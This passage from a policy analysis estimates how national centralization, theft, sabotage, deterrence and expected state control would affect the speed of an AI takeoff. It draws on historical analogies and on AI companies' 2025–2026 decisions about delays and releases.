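An American merger might prompt China to centralize its own AI development, and Forethought thinks China could be faster and more efficient at it. The next table uses Gan's equation to estimate the effect of China centralizing too. It assumes that China follows the same path as the United States, six months behind, which is the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's 4 to 8 month estimate of the American lead in raw capabilities. It also assumes that each country merges on the day its own takeoff begins and gains 4.5 times the compute, although that figure is an estimate for American companies. The last column gives the longest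 the United States could spend on the second half of the index and still finish first.

| What happens | US finishes | China finishes | Time for the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country merges | Month 18 | Month 24 | 9 months |
| Only the US merges | Month 11 | Month 24 | 15 months |
| Both merge | Month 11 | Month 17 | 8 months |
| Both merge, and the US project loses 30% of its productivity | Month 14 | Month 17 | 5 months |
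| Only the US merges, and China steals its model at the halfway point | Month 11 | Month 14 | 6 months |

If both countries merge their AI projects, the American lead is still six months, but both takeoffs are seven months shorter. China's response would cancel the benefit Forethought hopes for and make takeoff even faster, which Forethought worries about. If the American project were also less efficient than the Chinese one, the United States would have less time for the dangerous stage than if it had never merged its projects.

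China may gain less than this from pooling because it has fewer advanced chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says its chip industry is "probably many years behind" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

### Theft

A merged project would probably be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer security systems to protect and could draw on the government's own. But Forethought expects China to try harder to steal from it and to start earlier, before its defences were in place. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings for spies to target. Forethought can't tell whether theft would become more or less likely. Its best guess is that merging would intensify the race between the US and China and do little to improve the US's chances of winning.

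In the table, one theft at the halfway point brings China's finish forward by about ten months. China still finishes after the United States because it has fewer chips to run the stolen model on. The American advantage in chips would matter less if thieves took each new model as the project completed it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a US project to build superintelligence faces a dilemma. If espionage works, rivals keep pace with the project, but if good security prevents it, a rival that expects to lose may use force. They adopt the premise of those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps by making nuclear retaliation impossible. A state that believed this would see a successful foreign project as a threat to its survival, and might think a limited attack on data centres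 less risky than waiting.

Katzke and Futerman see three reasons a rival might not attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its power use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or the rival might think it could win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. The longer lead that Forethought hopes for might therefore provoke an attack.

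Spending nine months on the second half of the index, instead of rushing through it in two, would also give rivals seven more months to act. Fear of attack could therefore make officials hurry at the stage where they had planned to slow down.

### Whether sabotage slows takeoff

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project. Rivals would begin with espionage, then move to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data, and then to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Missile strikes on data centres would be close to a last resort. A state could try to hide its project underground,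 but construction would take three to five times as long, and insiders or hackers could still reach it.

The effect on speed depends on whether anyone carries out the threat. By Gan's equation, a single attack would cause only a short delay, because the project would keep receiving chips. If hackers ruined three months of work at the start of an 18-month takeoff, the project would finish only about one month late. The same attack in month 15 would delay it by 2.6 months. Destroying half of its chips on the first day would also delay it by only about a month if deliveries continued on schedule, because within six months the project would receive twice as many chips as it had lost. The delay would probably be longer than this, since replacement chips need buildings and power, and a rival that had attacked once could attack again.

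A blockade of Taiwan, which is central to the production of AI chips, would do far more damage. Forethought mentions that China might respond to an American merger this way. Like any halt in the growth of compute, a blockade could add more than a year to takeoff if it came at the start, but little if it came late. A state that wanted to use one to slow takeoff would therefore have to act early, perhaps before it knew how close its rival was. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

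Attacks on American projects alone would delay the world's first takeoff only until China reached takeoff. If China were six months behind and the United States lost more than six months, takeoff would happen first in China, only about six months later than it would have in the United States. Sabotage would have to hold back both countries to delay it much longer.

Mutual threats might slow AI development without any attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that under mutual deterrence each country slows its own development as well as its rival's. Barnett and Scher also think that the threat of sabotage alone could lead countries to police themselves, but only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing. Strict security would weaken both conditions. If governments made their projects very hard to hack, only missile threats would remain, a situation that *Against racing to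 AGI* describes as dangerously unstable.

Even a stable standoff might only postpone takeoff. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend it to last for decades, and they hope states will use it to agree on inspections. If both countries kept installing chips for customers during the standoff, the first to break away would have a large stock to use, which could make its takeoff much shorter. The AI Futures Project has the same worry about international agreements that collapse, and its Plan A therefore includes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

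### Slowing the leader also slows the follower

Much of China's AI progress comes from American work, according to the AI Futures Project. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered. If American companies slowed down, China would have weaker models to copy and less to steal. The project makes this argument in reply to opponents of pacing, who often say that China would overtake the United States.

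The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely, although the raw American lead is only 4 to 8 months. This implies that Chinese developers without new American models would progress at a third to two thirds of the speed at which American companies built that lead. China would then also lose 4 to 8 months of progress during a year's halt. The group's estimates are rough, and it doesn't explain how it reached them.

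Like Aschenbrenner, the AI Futures Project worries that China could steal whatever poorly protected American companies build. If companies slowed down while they improved their security, the United States could have a longer lead at the most dangerous levels of AI capability. The country could also speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

This argument is strongest before takeoff. Once Chinese developers have their own Automated Coder, they need American models less. Companies that keep their best models internal have also already prevented distillation, which requires access to a model's answers, so slowing down would add protection only against theft. A rule that sent more compute to customers might make copying easier, though the models China copied would be weaker than without the rule.

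### Whether China would hold back too

China might also slow down by choice. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow American rules because it wants safe AI too, which could lead to a formal agreement. Katzke and Futerman make the same case with game theory. They call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would race whatever the other did.

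In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back whenever it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The result depends heavily on what a lone racer gets. At 9 points, the chance would have to exceed one half, and above 10 the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rate racing alone poorly because the racer still risks war, losing control of its AI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Someone who believes the United States could win safely would value racing alone much more highly.

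Chinese officials would think the United States less likely to hold back if it announced a national project to beat China, and more likely to hold back if it adopted a limit they could verify.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in autumn 2026

On 24 September, before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments still agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both, though the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence". In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US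 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would cover or when they would begin.

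Nothing the two governments have published limits training runs, research or chips, so the talks haven't directly changed the speed of takeoff. The incident channel could still help prevent a war, because a government whose training run failed could ask its rival about it before assuming sabotage. The two leaders were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

American policy on chips has a more immediate effect. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. This should slow the growth of China's compute and lengthen the American lead. Analysts told CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Beijing was prepared to respond to further restrictions with its own.

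### What would show who is right

The simplest test would be to watch the gap between the best American and Chinese models while American companies slowed down. If Chinese developers kept up their usual pace, a complete American halt would let them close a gap of 4 to 8 months in 4 to 8 months. If the AI Futures Project is right, closing the gap would take them about a year. A partial slowdown would give a weaker but still useful signal if it lasted long enough. The comparison would have to include American companies' internal models, because otherwise a company that only stopped releasing new ones would appear to have slowed down.

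Forethought's questions would be harder to answer before an American merger, but Beijing's reaction to smaller steps would offer clues. If Beijing began moving chips from several companies into one project soon after Washington expanded its control, a merger would probably gain the United States little lead. Intelligence agencies could test Katzke and Futerman's dilemma by watching how China responded as American security improved. If China shifted from attempting theft to trying to damage data centres or interrupt chip supplies, better security would be making an attack more likely.

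## How firms behave when they see state control coming

No government has yet taken over a leading AI developer, so predictions that companies would race, hide their progress, hold back or stop building data centres rest mostly on economic models. But landowners, weapons laboratories and chip buyers have all seen restrictions coming, and for some of them there are good enough records to measure how they responded.

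### Landowners and woodpeckers

The best measurements come from pine forests in North Carolina. The Endangered Species Act bars American landowners from damaging the habitat of a listed species that lives on their land. If the species lives only nearby, they can still legally cut down the trees that might attract it.

*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) studied how this affected the red-cockaded woodpecker, which prefers to nest in pines more than 70 years old. Federal guidelines from 1985 required landowners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Leaving 200 acres of mature pine standing cost $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber at mid-1990s prices, and the law offered no compensation.

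Lueck and Michael used records of 1,199 forest plots from 1984 to 1990 and counted the woodpecker colonies near each one. They controlled for the age, species and value of the trees. With no colonies within 15 miles, an owner had a 44.1% chance of harvesting a 50-year-old stand during those years. With 171 colonies in that radius, the average for the area with the most birds, the chance was 50.9%. Owners there cut their trees about three years younger than owners with few birds nearby. Lueck and Michael think this average probably reflects a few owners who changed their plans a lot. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years.

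The study compares different places at the same time, so unmeasured differences between them could explain part of the result. But *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang 2004) also found that landowners near woodpeckers were more likely to cut their timber.

In a follow-up paper, Lueck and Michael (2004) found that early cutting had become uncommon by the 1990s. In 1992 officials had drafted rules that halved the acreage an owner had to protect, and in 1995 they began promising no further restrictions to owners who protected an agreed number of birds. Other things also changed between the two decades, but the timing suggests that a believable promise can stop people from rushing.

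Cutting early also cost owners little money, because an owner who cared only about timber would have cut at 30 to 35 years anyway. An AI company that moves chips from customers to research loses revenue immediately, which should make its response weaker.

### Rules with a known date

Landowners near woodpeckers didn't know whether the birds would ever come to their land. A rule with a known start date can cause a much larger rush. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report that North Carolina landowners drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland in a few months of 1999 as they usually did in a year, after state regulators proposed stricter limits on drainage.

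Governments have similarly rushed to test nuclear weapons before a halt. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union also stopped. The United States then carried out 37 tests in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October, more than the 32 in all of 1957, though many of the 37 were small safety experiments. The American total for 1958 was 77. The Soviet total was 34, about twice as many as the year before. Part of the American increase came from a large Pacific series that had begun in April, so the Nevada tests are the clearer sign of a rush.

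The weapons laboratories could hurry because they already had devices and designs to test. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested in 1959 or 1960, but design work continued. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961 and carried out 59 tests by the end of the year. The rebound after a pause in AI research would be similar, except that chips would accumulate instead of designs.

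Chinese companies have responded to American export controls by buying early. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips. China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, just before new Dutch licensing rules stopped deliveries of some of ASML's more advanced models. ASML said it was filling older Chinese orders while customers elsewhere postponed theirs. China's share was still 49% in the first half of 2024, which suggests the deadline was only part of the reason.

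Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, shortly before the US government began requiring licences for them. They may have feared a ban, but the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that winter had also raised demand for chips to run AI models.

In each of these cases, people could keep what they had gained before the rule took effect. Nobody could make a landowner put trees back, and an export ban didn't reach chips that had already arrived in China. A government takeover is different because the state would take the finished model too. These cases are therefore better evidence that companies would rush ahead of a speed limit or a chip restriction than that they would rush ahead of a takeover.

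An AI company also has less room to speed up before state control arrives than a landowner draining land. Raising the research share from 50% to the 95% limit in Gan's baseline would make progress only 38% faster, compared with the 15- to 20-fold increase in drainage. The company could speed up further by buying chips early, as Chinese companies did, but only if suppliers had chips to sell.

### Forests and oil wells

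For the fear of losing property altogether, the most relevant evidence comes from Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, a paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2000. They assume that each year an owner faces some probability $\pi$ of losing an investment. A future dollar is then worth only

$$\frac{1-\pi}{1+r}$$

of a dollar a year earlier, where $r$ is the interest rate. The fear of confiscation therefore makes owners impatient, as it does Gan's companies.

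Bohn and Deacon estimated how countries' total investment varied with their type of government and with political violence. They used these estimates to build an index of how insecure ownership was in each country, and tested whether the index helped explain what happened to forests and oil.

Forest cover was lower where ownership was less secure. Clearing trees takes mostly labour, and leaving them standing is an investment whose returns may go to someone else. But countries with less secure ownership explored for oil more slowly and also extracted it more slowly, apparently because extraction needs expensive equipment. So an oil company that fears losing its field may not pump faster, even from the wells it already has.

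The comparison between countries can't fully separate the effect of insecure ownership from other effects of bad government. Later writers also disagree about what to expect. Laurent-Lucchetti and Santugini (2012), in *Ownership risk and the use of common-pool natural resources*, call the evidence mixed. They explain this with a model in which the state may exclude some of the companies sharing a resource, and nobody knows in advance which ones. AI developers would be in a similar position if they expected the government to build its project around one of them.

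AI resembles both forests and oil. New data centres are like oil, since they need huge spending years before they earn anything. Software progress on existing chips is more like forests, because a company can use the chips today without building anything. But research is also an investment, because chips used for research can't serve paying customers, and the better model that results will earn money only later.

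The next table shows how much of its expected income a company would keep if the state had a 2% chance each month of seizing everything without payment.

| Use of chips or money | When the income arrives | Share of income kept |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Immediately | Almost all |
| A better way to run existing models | After about a month | 98% |
| A new model that takes six months to train and sells for a year | Months 7 to 18 | 78% |
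| A data centre that takes two years to build and earns for five | Years 3 to 7 | 36% |

Fear of a state takeover should reduce spending on data centres the most. It should also make long training runs less attractive than serving customers. Earlier estimates based on Gan's model gave the opposite result for research, because his condition for accepting a month of delay leaves out the customer revenue that research displaces. These estimates probably overstate how much companies would rush, especially before takeoff.

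A company that was reluctant to invest at the start of takeoff might be eager to rush near the end, when a rush would be most dangerous. In the 18-month scenario, its chance of losing everything before finishing falls from about 30% at the start to 6% by month 15. Research also pays off sooner as models improve faster.

### Europe's 2025 deadline

The European Union's AI Act gave AI developers a deadline they could have tried to beat. Its duties for general-purpose models, such as documenting how a model was trained, took effect on 2 August 2025. Models on the European market before that date had until August 2027 to comply, so a company that released a model in late July would have had two more years to meet the requirements.

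OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the deadline, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. If either company had cared much about the extra two years, it would probably have tried to release its model a week earlier. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, before the deadline, but we can't tell whether the deadline affected the timing unless we know when the company had planned to release it.

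The test is weak because companies had little to gain by rushing. The European Commission couldn't enforce the new duties until August 2026. Its guidelines also treat later versions built on the same large training run as the same model, so a company could improve a model it already sold without necessarily losing the extra time. The Act doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI, either. Companies that didn't rush before this deadline might still rush before a stricter one.

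According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentator's post on techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought this had probably cost the company much of a lead of several months. A company rushing to release products before the government tightened its control over releases would not have waited four months, although Anthropic could still have used the model for its own research.

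### The statements of 30 November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the full paragraph in which he wrote that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI.

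If any model advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it to help make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

These measures would have little direct effect on takeoff. By Gan's equation, even if a company stopped all its research for six weeks at the start of takeoff, it would finish only about 17 days late. Anthropic is delaying one training run, and its researchers can keep working on other things. If every company waited 14 days before using each improvement, takeoff would last about three weeks longer than the 18 months in his baseline.

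They matter more as evidence of how a company behaves when it expects regulation. A company that wanted to beat a new law would have started training in November, before the new Congress meets in January. Anthropic delayed its training instead. It could do so partly because a law was unlikely to pass before January, and it may still expect to finish training before Congress passes anything.

Altman and Brockman proposed shared capability limits the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they say OpenAI's pause in September hurt its competitive position.

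Both companies are asking for rules that would bind their rivals as well as themselves, as we would expect if each wanted to slow down without falling behind. It is harder to tell how sincere they are, because Trump opposes binding rules and so asking for a law carries little risk for them at the moment. They might also prefer a law they helped design to a state takeover. In that case they would be responding to expected government control, but not by rushing.

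Amodei's proposal doesn't look like an attempt to get a weak law. A company worried about strict state laws would normally want a mild federal law that overrides them. Earlier proposals in Congress would have done this, thezvi notes. Amodei instead wants federal law to set a minimum that most state laws could exceed, and he wants companies that comply with it to remain liable for the harm they cause.

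### Whether the delay was real

Outsiders can't easily check that Anthropic planned to start in November. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The techtrenches.dev post makes a similar complaint, and adds that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research and when its security is good enough.

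The strongest evidence that Anthropic really moved the run is that it told investors first. According to the techtrenches.dev post, the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October for its stock market listing already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even this critic believes the delay was real.

Anthropic may not have lost much ground, either. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post said safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If so, the two companies slowed down at roughly the same time without a law requiring it. That resembles the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but both companies had security problems to fix, so we can't conclude that either was waiting for the other.

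### Stock market listings

Anthropic's listing on 19 November gave it reasons to appear both fast and careful. The listing raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI. Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, ten days earlier. It may have wanted new products to show investors, but an outsider who saw only those dates might think it was rushing to get ahead of the government.

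A stock market listing can also give a company a financial reason to talk about safety. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei's essay came out. The techtrenches.dev post suggests that investors didn't see the delay as costly, but it also notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because Anthropic was joining MSCI's global indexes. We can't separate the two effects, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward companies for slowing down.

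Faster research doesn't show that a company is rushing to get ahead of regulation. METR, which has studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers think much of the speedup came from AI helping with the work. Evaluators could test whether fear of regulation also played a part by checking whether the company used a larger share of its compute for research after events that made new rules more likely, such as the June restrictions or the November elections.

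### Bills for chips

Developers also have to pay for the compute they have already ordered. In November 2025, Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. He expected the company's annualised revenue to be just over $20 billion by the end of 2025. The same month, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. A company with such large bills needs better models to attract enough customers, so it has a reason to hurry even if it expects no intervention.

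A company with bills to pay would find a halt that left its chips idle much harder to bear than a delayed training run, because it could use the chips to serve customers during the delay.

The commitments also suggest that companies don't take the risk of uncompensated seizure very seriously. If OpenAI had thought the state had a 2% chance each month of taking everything, it would have had little reason to sign eight-year contracts, and its suppliers would have had little reason to rely on its promises. Its behaviour fits better with an expectation that Washington will keep supporting AI companies, or at least pay them if it takes over. That expectation may change if officials carry out one of their threats. Until then, companies will keep receiving the chips they have ordered and will have to find a use for them.
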